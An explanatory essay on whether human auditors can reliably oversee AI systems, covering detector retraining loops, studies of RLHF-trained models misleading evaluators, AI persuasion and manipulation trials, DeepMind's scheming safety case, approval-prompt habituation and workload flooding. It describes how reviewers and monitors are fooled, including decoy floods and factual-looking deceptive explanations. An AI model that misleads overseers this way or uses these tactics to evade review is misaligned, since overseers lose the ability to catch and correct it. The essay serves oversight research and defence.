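Miller and colleagues simulated reviewers using the results of scans run at least eight months after the files first appeared. They also tested reviewers who made mistakes. When reviewers caught 80% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, the same rates as the auditors in the example with a million cases, the detector's catch rate fell by only about five percentage points.

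That is reassuring only about ordinary errors, because the simulated mistakes were random. Suppose auditors review 100 attacks, ten of each of ten types, and label 80 of them correctly. If their 20 mistakes are spread evenly, the detector gets eight correct labels and two wrong ones for every type, and can learn to flag all ten types. With the same 80% catch rate, the mistakes could instead all fall on two types that somebody designed to deceive auditors. The detector would then get only wrong labels for those two types and learn to treat them as harmless.

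More recent malware research has not dealt with this. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), the best method for updating a detector with few new labels does not account for adversarial robustness, and neither do the other continual-learning methods the paper reviews. Labels are scarce because experts have to take each program apart by hand or watch it run in isolation for a long time. When a developer has fewer labels, each wrong one is likely to have more influence on the detector.

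A simplified model shows how the loop can improve or weaken the detector. Suppose the detector initially flags 90% of one type of attack. Each retraining halves its miss rate if auditors blocked most of the examples they saw, and halves its catch rate if they released most of them.

| | Auditors catch 80%: detector flags | Auditors catch 80%: attacks succeed | Auditors catch 30%: detector flags | Auditors catch 30%: attacks succeed |
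|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 28% | 90% | 73% |
| After one retraining | 95% | 24% | 45% | 87% |
| After two retrainings | 97.5% | 22% | 22.5% | 93% |

Each retraining improves the detector and makes the system a little safer if the auditors are good, but quickly makes it worse if they are deceived. After two retrainings with deceived auditors, more than three quarters of these attacks go through without anyone seeing them. If the auditors then learned to recognise the trick, they would have few examples left to correct.

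Real detectors switch less sharply between improving and getting worse. Honest payments that resemble the attack also affect what a detector learns, and a careful developer would check a new version before using it. But deceived auditors can still make the detector worse.

### Does the loop need a robust human?

In the online discussion of FAR.AI's 2023 paper on vulnerable machine-learning systems, one commenter argued that a reward model doesn't need to be robust if people keep correcting it during training, because it only has to be right about what the main system is currently producing. In the commenter's view, a less robust reward model would just need more human labels, and larger models generally need fewer.

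One co-author accepted this up to a point but doubted that people could keep up. A manageable number of corrections might be enough if each one deals with many related exploits, but the number could grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits separately. The co-author also worried that once training has rewarded bad behaviour, a later correction might teach the system to hide the behaviour better instead of removing it.

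To avoid the second problem, the author proposed that developers let the main system exploit the reward model, collect human scores of the results, and then discard that version of the system. They would restart from an earlier copy with the corrected reward model, so the system would never keep anything it learned from a mistaken reward. The author expected this to need many more labels.

The two disagreed about how many corrections people would have to make, but not about whether the corrections would be right. The commenter said that people must be able to withstand the AI system but treated that as a separate problem, whereas for escalation it is the main one. If a registrar falls for a particular forgery, more labels from that registrar will only teach the detector more firmly that the forgery is harmless.

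The commenter was also considering situations where no single mistake is disastrous. A chatbot that earns some undeserved scores does little harm before people correct them. But the museum loses $18,400 the first time the registrar is wrong, and retraining the detector won't recover the money. Where a single failure would be very serious, the commenter set a much stricter standard, under which the reward model must never give a very bad output a decent score.

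The loop doesn't need a robust human auditor if the truth emerges another way. For example, the lender may call to say that nobody has collected the sculpture, and the museum can then relabel the payment as fraudulent, whatever the registrar thought at the time. Miller and colleagues similarly took their correct answers from scans made months later. Fraudulent payments and malware are often discovered eventually, but a misleading summary or a flawed piece of safety research may not be, and a wrong verdict on it can then stay in the training data indefinitely.

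## How often persuasive AI material misleads reviewers

The million-case example used invented catch rates of 80% and 30%. Researchers have measured how often AI-written material misleads real people, but their results don't always yield a catch rate. Some experiments count wrong verdicts. Others measure how much people trust an answer, which option they choose or how far their opinions move, and those results are harder to apply to an auditor.

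### Answers trained to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to notice, even when nobody asks it to deceive.

The study used two tasks. In the reading task, a small language model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 4,000 words) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five native English speakers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the programming task, another small model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could write tests and run the program. In both tasks, reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts.

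The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model each time. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. In a pilot of the programming task, students had usually run two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

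| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

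Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. The share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35% in the first row, from 53% to 30% in the second and from 70% to 52% in the third. The paper's abstract gives the increases in accepted errors for the first and third rows as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong answers in both rows.

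Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the models were trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

After training, the reading model was better at inventing plausible statistics, choosing quotations that helped its case and keeping its argument consistent. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and people noticed. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code. Students who couldn't follow it had to rely on tests, and the faulty programs passed them. In one pair of programs, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only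 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but was easier to recognise as faulty.

Training selected for misleading output even though no adversary was involved. The models trained only against a stand-in for human approval, not against the evaluators, but the effect carried over to people, as it had for Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the models misled people far less often.

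The detector may not help either. Earlier researchers had used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and it almost perfectly recognised a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The same method did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval. If the museum's agent picked up its persuasive habits in training, a detector of this kind might never send the agent's payments to the registrar.

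The evaluators had three minutes to read 4,000 words, much less time than most auditors would want, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also very small by current standards. Later work has looked mainly at how such training changes a model's language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of its answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark about marketplace sales, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). The benchmark results support the explanation offered in 2024, but they measure what the model wrote and don't show how many readers believed it.

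### Reviewers with twenty minutes and a search engine

More time might solve much of the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*, as part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They told participants that an AI system was right most of the time but not always. It was right on three questions out of four. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, so most participants could not answer them from their own knowledge.

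In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, discussed each one with the AI system and answered again. They spent about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by adopting the answer the system gave when asked directly.

The system's direct answer was wrong on exactly one of each participant's four questions, or 192 in all, and participants answered 72 of those (about 38%) correctly. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the system's correct answers. The 38% figure overstates how often they caught the system's errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the system had changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40 cases, participants found contradictions in what the system told them or worked out the answer by questioning it from several angles. But Recchia and colleagues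 doubted that looking for contradictions would work against a model that deceives competently.

In the example with a million cases, escalating to auditors as good as these participants would be worthwhile only if the harm from releasing an attack were less than about 15 times the value of releasing an ordinary case. For the freight deposit, the harm was 37 times the value. A museum whose registrar knew as little about customs as the participants knew about Lojban would therefore do better to block every flagged payment.

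The second experiment came closer to an auditor's working conditions. It used 106 freelancers who had already done a short version of the task satisfactorily. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a first estimate, read an answer and its reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They earned $17.50 per question, and the second wave of recruits also got $15 for nearly every correct answer. About half of the freelancers received a list of AI-written questions to help them check GPT-4's answers and reasoning.

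Those without the list scored 74% and those with it 73%. The freelancers did around 1,700 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question, and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. The research also raised their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, though by less than in its correct ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and participants may have become surer of the conclusion each time they confirmed one of them.

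A thief could exploit this with a freight invoice that names the right sculpture, port and exhibition date. A conscientious registrar can spend an hour confirming these true details and end up more willing to pay.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two scored 50% and 58%. This would fit the explanation that reading the AI's answer first held the best researchers back, but a group of ten is too small to show it.

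### Where earlier successes came from

These results looked worse than those of Bowman and colleagues, who found in 2022 that people working with a language model did better on hard questions than either did alone. Bowman and colleagues thought participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

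The researchers proposed a simpler explanation, that people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. A team can do well this way even if nobody is good at spotting the model's errors, as long as the people know some things the model doesn't, but the benefit shrinks as models learn more.

A registrar who can phone the lender has a private source, so she keeps her advantage even as models learn more. The freelancers had only the public web, and the researchers had reworded the questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the exact text.

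The experiments also tested honest mistakes, not attacks. GPT-4 gave its best answers, and nobody selected questions for having fooled earlier participants. In the conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that the disappointing results apply to the simple methods tested and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### What makes a wrong explanation convincing

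*When AI Persuades* examined explanations that somebody had shaped deliberately. Its imagined attacker cannot change the question or the AI system's wrong answer, only the way the explanation presents that answer. The researchers varied four features:

- the form of reasoning, such as an analogy or a step-by-step account;
- the evidence, such as citations and statistics or an equation;
- the tone, which could be neutral, flattering or sympathetic;
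- the presentation, either plain text or text with visual emphasis.

The 205 participants came from an American university and from Amazon's crowd-working site. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI system's answer and explanation. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong. Before the study, the researchers had another AI system score how trustworthy the explanations seemed and removed the lowest-scoring ones, which is a mild form of adversarial selection. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

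The study's main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = average trust in wrong answers − average trust in right answers

Overall, participants rated their trust in right answers roughly 0.4 points higher than their trust in wrong ones. About 65% of the ratings rested mainly on the explanation, and these averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference of only 0.06. When participants relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Participants therefore had some ability to recognise errors, but very little of it came from reading the explanations.

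Difficulty made a large difference. On easy questions, wrong answers averaged 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by about 0.2 points. The subject mattered too:

| Subject | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
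| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

The researchers suggest that wrong answers are more persuasive in subjects where an explanation can sound factual and authoritative, and less persuasive where readers can follow the reasoning and see where it fails. An explanation of a customs deposit, full of tariff codes and percentages, probably belongs in the first group.

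The two most effective combinations both used citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy were generally less effective than a neutral tone. An auditor who watches for pleading and pressure may therefore be watching for the less effective attacks.

However, a trust rating doesn't show what someone would decide, and a person who rates an answer 4.7 out of 7 might still refuse to pay $18,400 based on it. The study is good evidence that people struggled to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, but weaker evidence that the framing was the cause, because the answers also differed in other ways.

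### Google DeepMind's figure of 35% to 56%

An outside review of a safety case produced a higher and more direct figure for AI influence. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation.

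In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their three-month review of the safety case. They objected that it relied too heavily on human oversight, citing Google DeepMind's own "decision sabotage" test, one of five it used to measure stealth. They report that current models in this test swayed human decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection.

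Converting this range into a miss rate for auditors would require knowing how often the same people would have chosen badly without the model, and whether anyone had asked them to look for deception. Barrett and colleagues thought the test measured a real route to sabotage but was a poor measure of stealth, because a model could also succeed through persuasiveness, speed, weak oversight or time pressure on the user. Google DeepMind had acknowledged that its human comparison groups for the stealth tests were small and their results noisy. The range is still evidence against assuming that people notice when an AI system is steering them.

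### Large trials of persuasion

The biggest experiments measure changes of opinion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) covers nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. People discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro over at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden aim, such as getting them to favour the riskier of two funds. A comparison group read cards that were just as one-sided.

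Some participants talked to a version of the model that had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a version with the same kind of hidden aim but instructions not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their views with small amounts of money that seemed real.

Talking to the model changed more people's minds about policy and investment than the cards did. It also made people in the investment studies more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen plan, and made people in the policy studies more willing to sign a petition, though not significantly more likely to donate. The model was least effective on supplements, where the version told not to deceive strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Results also differed by country, with the largest differences between India and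 the other two.

On policy questions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it wasn't, yet the two versions changed about as many minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of belief, while casting doubt on other sources and disparaging opponents were associated with more. These are correlations, since the researchers did not assign the tactics at random, but they suggest that a detector trained to flag manipulative wording could miss much of what persuades people.

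According to Akbulut and colleagues, other large trials suggest that information is the main driver of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the factual richness of a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored them to the listener. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The evidence on tailoring conflicts. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects, but the two teams defined and carried out tailoring differently. Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) found that models could be more persuasive than humans who had a financial incentive to succeed.

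In all three kinds of experiment, then, people were convinced by material that looked factual. Dense factual content changed political opinions, citations and statistics accompanied high trust in wrong answers, and invented evidence helped to win approval from Wen and colleagues' evaluators. This is a problem for auditors because they need facts to reach a sound verdict. The registrar can safely ignore a plea for sympathy, but she has to consider the tariff code.

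### From a changed opinion to a wrong verdict

Someone who comes to prefer a risky fund or support a farm subsidy may have been persuaded by a good argument rather than made a mistake. In the Google DeepMind trials, the funds and supplements were fictitious and neither choice was correct, so a change of mind shows that a participant was influenced, but not that they made an error.

A change of opinion also doesn't change the verdict unless it moves someone past the point at which they would act. Suppose the registrar releases a payment only when she is at least 90% sure that it is honest. An explanation that raises her confidence by ten percentage points will lead her to release the payment if she started at 82%, but not if she started at 50%. The average shift in a persuasion trial is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks would succeed. That depends on how many start with her confidence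 just below 90%, and a thief who can choose will send those.

The approval threshold also affects the experiments on verdicts. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators for their confidence in steps of 25% and counted anything above 50% as approval. After training, the programming model won approval mostly at 75% confidence, because the student evaluators knew that the problems were hard. An auditor who released only programs that seemed certain to work would have stopped many of these, but would also have blocked many good programs. In the reading task, training the model left more evaluators completely certain that wrong answers were correct, so a stricter threshold would have helped less.

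### How participants differ from trained auditors

Most people in these experiments were not specialists in what they were judging. *When AI Persuades* acknowledges that doctors or lawyers might react differently in their own work, where they are responsible for the outcome. Its results give some reason to expect this, since participants who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People with a bachelor's or master's degree lowered their trust in wrong answers by nearly 0.6 points, compared with about 0.2 for those with less formal education.

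General experience in a field may not be enough, though. In the experiment with freelancers, people who reported some medical or legal experience did not do significantly better. Zhou and colleagues' radiologists and Shenoy and colleagues' auditors also missed many attacks in their own areas, but neither of these two studies used persuasion, so they don't measure how well experts resist an argument.

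The freelancers were warned that the system was sometimes wrong, but not that it might be trying to deceive them. That warning gave them no reason to suspect that the true details in an answer were included to win their trust. An auditor who expects an attack might be more skeptical of the same details.

*When AI Persuades* offers some evidence that suspicion grows. Participants who had just rated one wrong answer as untrustworthy gave the next answer an average trust rating of 4.1, while those who had done so ten times in a row gave it about 2. But people who are suspicious by nature are more likely to give ten low ratings in a row, so the drop may reflect their disposition more than what they had learned. They are also suspicious of honest answers. Average trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 over the whole sequence, even though three quarters of the answers were wrong. An auditor would have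 far less reason to become wary, since more than 99% of escalated cases may be honest.

Low stakes probably explain some of the errors, but bonuses did not remove them. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference. In the second, participants offered a $15 bonus scored 74% and 75%, compared with 72% and 74% in the first wave, and their confidence in wrong answers grew in the same way. A registrar who could lose her job over a bad payment has a stronger motive than these bonuses provided. She also has colleagues, records and a telephone, which the participants did not have.

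None of the attackers could study a particular reviewer's past verdicts or send a second version after the first had failed. The freelancers' experiment used whatever wrong answers GPT-4 happened to give. The catch rate was 38% for people working outside their knowledge. A trained registrar may therefore do better than that against an ordinary forgery, but worse against one that has already worked on other registrars.

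## How workload and rare attacks wear auditors down

The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers judged 48 of them over several weeks, and about a quarter of the answers were wrong. An auditor may get through 48 cases before lunch, nearly all of them honest. People who write about human oversight often call what happens next "fatigue", but the word covers four different mechanisms:

- attention falls during a long shift;
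- people miss rare targets more often than common ones;
- people stop reading a prompt they have seen many times;
- people make less effort when a system is usually right.

Escalation can ease one of these and make another worse.

### Attention during a shift

European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested longer sessions at an international airport. For four months, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Software sometimes added a picture of a banned item to the X-ray of a real bag, and the researchers counted how many of these items the screeners found.

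The two groups found 85.5% and 85.7% of the planted items. Among screeners on the longer shifts, detection fell over time only when they handled many images a minute. They worked faster as the shift went on, sent fewer bags for a manual search and missed more of the planted items. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, cited by Buser and colleagues, found the same pattern. Detection stayed level at slower rates, but above 5.4 images a minute it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

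Results for longer periods are mixed. *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) analysed certified screeners who worked for four hours or 1,000 images, and found that both detections and false alarms fell. The screeners could tell threats from harmless items as well as before, but had become less willing to report a threat. In a simulation, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) found no decline over an hour, with or without breaks.

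Time on task alone therefore seems to reduce detection only modestly, at least over an hour. Differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as shift length, workload, date and time of day combined. If auditors are like screeners in this respect, a thief gains more by reaching a weak auditor than by waiting for a good one to tire. However, the airport's screeners could stop when they felt tired, while an auditor with a daily quota may not be able to.

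Escalation helps here because auditors have far fewer cases to read than if they checked everything. The benefit disappears if the employer cuts staff until each auditor is as busy as before.

### Rare attacks

Only about 0.3% of women who attend breast cancer screening have cancer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this rarity causes radiologists to miss cancers. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

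The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same ones in the laboratory. The settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Laboratory experiments that change only the prevalence find a similar effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a well-known 2005 experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%.

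The usual explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something they rarely see. Caruso, Fox and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. The largest shifts came from small studies, so the average may be too high.

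A stricter standard of evidence also reduces false alarms. The radiologists' false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be chance. Accepting more misses to get fewer false alarms is a poor trade when misses are expensive. Suppose the auditors in the example with a million cases had the radiologists' error rates. At the laboratory rates, escalation would beat blocking every flagged case as long as a released attack cost less than about 67 times the value of a released ordinary case. At the clinical rates, the limit would be about 30 times. In the freight deposit example the ratio is 37, so escalation would be better at the laboratory rates and blocking would be better at the clinical rates.

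Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. They compared how 60 people searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. If they are right, rarity and inattention overlap as causes of missed targets.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned the right answer after each decision, because constant confirmation that nothing was there taught them to expect nothing. An auditor may wait months to learn that a payment was fraudulent, so laboratory studies with instant feedback may exaggerate the effect on auditors. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the reverse and count more things as targets when real ones become scarce.

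Escalation eases rarity more directly than it eases the other three mechanisms, because attacks are more common among flagged cases. But attacks still made up only 8.3% of escalated cases in the example with a million cases, which is low by laboratory standards, and 0.8% of escalated requests in the example with hundreds of museums. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or below.

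An attacker can also pick a method that auditors rarely see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A registrar who sees a false invoice every week may be alert to invoices and still miss the first forged customs notice she receives.

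### Repeated prompts

Habituation is a weaker response to something that keeps recurring. It differs from tiredness because a person can be fresh and still click through a familiar box without reading it. AI agents can cause habituation by asking for approval often. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask people to approve individual actions while the agent works. One request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts. Wang and colleagues write that users become "OK-button machines" and compare them to people who click past browser security warnings.

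Anthropic ran the largest experiment on this with Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

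The fall in refusals fits habituation, but testers who had answered 50 prompts had also been working for longer, so some of it may be due to tiredness. Habituation within the session can't explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even near the start. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, or cared little about what happened in a test environment that wasn't theirs. Anthropic was also comparing human approval with a classifier that it sells. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those that the testers refused.

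Nobody had disguised the commands or argued for them, so a thief who hides a dangerous request among routine ones may not need the persuasive skill that the experiments on explanations measured.

People also escape repeated prompts by switching them off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. An auditor's measured catch rate omits the cases that skip review this way, because the auditor never sees them.

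Escalation reduces habituation if it makes prompts rare. At the software company Gusto, which uses Anthropic's classifier, only about 10% of sessions contain a blocked action. But a detector with many false alarms can bring habituation back, as with the emergency-room alarms that Brandwine described. The registrar who has released her last 60 flagged payments has learned that flags are usually false alarms.

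### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company later put the figure at 97%. An approval rate alone can't show that users are careless, because it depends on how many requests deserved approval.

In the example with a million cases, 91.7% of the escalated cases were honest, so auditors who never made a mistake would approve 91.7% of them. Auditors who read nothing and blocked 7% at random would have almost the same approval rate, 93%, but would catch only 7% of the attacks. If people review all of an agent's actions and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a 93% approval rate may even mean that they are refusing too many.

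Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so the same people don't approve everything they see. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they have spotted a danger. Finding out whether reviewers are careless requires showing them requests known to be bad, as Anthropic did with the testers.

### Relying on a system that is usually right

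People may also try less hard because effort seldom changes the outcome. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, spent less time on each résumé, and more often simply chose the candidate the AI recommended. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

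Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when an AI system's prediction was confident, yet gave its predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Together, these tendencies would make an auditor less reliable. For example, the registrar might only glance at a payment because the detector has already examined it, then release it despite the detector's warning.

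When a case is escalated, the registrar may rely on either the detector or the museum's agent. If she defers to the detector, she blocks whatever it flags, which stops attacks but makes her review pointless. If she relies on the agent, whose explanations are true in most of the cases she sees, she releases too much. A score just above the threshold may also reassure her.

Over months or years, reliance on automation can erode skill as well as effort. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend to AI agents an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when the machine fails. The paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. It describes experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a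 reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A misleading agent could exploit both assumptions.

Escalation probably worsens this loss of skill. A registrar who once arranged every loan knew which freight companies her lenders used and what their invoices looked like. If she now sees only flagged payments, she may forget what an ordinary payment looks like.

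*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much unaided work people need to keep their skills. Suppose that a person learns from working through the AI's failures and loses skill when the AI does the work. The share of cases the person must work on to stay at the same level is

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

People need more practice when the AI fails less often, because they learn from its failures. If a person learns from failures ten times as fast as their skill fades, they must work on half the cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time.

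This depends heavily on assuming that people learn nothing from checking correct outputs. The paper shows that the share still rises with the AI's reliability unless checking a correct output teaches as much as working through a failure, but the rise may be small. If a correct output teaches half as much, the share in the same example rises only from about 15% to 17%.

### The price of vigilance

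Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, showed that reliable AI also makes it more expensive to get people to make an effort. If an employer pays people for correct results and the AI is nearly always right, people can earn almost the full amount by accepting whatever it produces. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says that managers may then reasonably forgo human oversight, delay using the AI, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

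A small example shows where the cost comes from. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong. A reviewer who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of its errors, and the effort costs her e² dollars. She receives R dollars for each case with a correct final result. Effort therefore gains her, on average,

peR − e²

The auditor's expected payoff is largest when she catches a share e = pR/2 of the errors, where p is the AI's error rate and R is what she gains, in dollars, by catching an error rather than missing it. To have her catch half of the errors, the employer must set R at 1/p, which is $10 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $100 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $1,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. In all three cases, her effort costs her 25 cents per case reviewed.

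Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate payment rules based only on accuracy may cost less, but their cost also grows without limit as p approaches zero. Planted test cases avoid the problem because the employer decides how often they appear.

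The proofs assume that people care only about money and effort, and that pay can't fall below zero. A registrar who takes pride in her work, or fears dismissal, may stay careful for an ordinary salary. The result explains why bonuses for accuracy work poorly, but it doesn't show that keeping auditors vigilant is unaffordable.

Escalation greatly reduces what an employer must pay an auditor to make an effort. Suppose her lazy option is to release every case. If she reviewed all million cases, releasing would be wrong 0.1% of the time, and the employer would have to pay $1,000 a case. Among the escalated cases, releasing is wrong 8.3% of the time, and the employer would have to pay about $12 a case.

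Better AI can raise or lower that figure, depending on which system improves. If the detector flags only 0.1% of ordinary cases instead of 1%, nearly half of the escalated cases are attacks, and a payment of about $2 is enough. But if attacks become ten times rarer and the detector stays the same, they make up only 0.9% of escalated cases, and the required payment rises to about $112.

### Workload as a target

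An adversary can also make auditors busier. The detector in the example flagged 10,890 of a million cases. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 907 hours. If they all arrive in one day, 40 auditors working eight hours each have 320 hours in total, or about 1 minute 46 seconds per case. Spending five minutes on each case that day would take 114 auditors.

Now suppose that an adversary sends 12,100 harmless requests that look suspicious, and the detector flags 90% of them. Total traffic rises by only 1.2%, but the number of flagged cases doubles, which cuts the auditors' time for each to 53 seconds. The auditors also see thousands more false alarms, and attacks fall from 8.3% of the cases they review to 4.1%. The adversary risks little, since each request may be an odd but genuine invoice for $12.

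The company could keep five minutes for each case it reviews and leave some cases unread. Its auditors would then review about 35% of flagged cases on a normal day and 18% during the flood. If the company releases the unread cases, most attacks succeed, and if it blocks them, the adversary has shut out thousands of honest customers. Reviewing the highest-scoring cases first doesn't solve this, because the adversary can make the decoys look more suspicious than the real attack.

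Attackers already use this method against login systems. In 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password set off one login-approval request after another until the contractor accepted one.

Social media companies face an everyday version of this problem. In 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or some four million posts a month for each reviewer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that a fixed threshold for human review works badly when the numbers of posts and reviewers keep changing, because it sends reviewers too many posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones.

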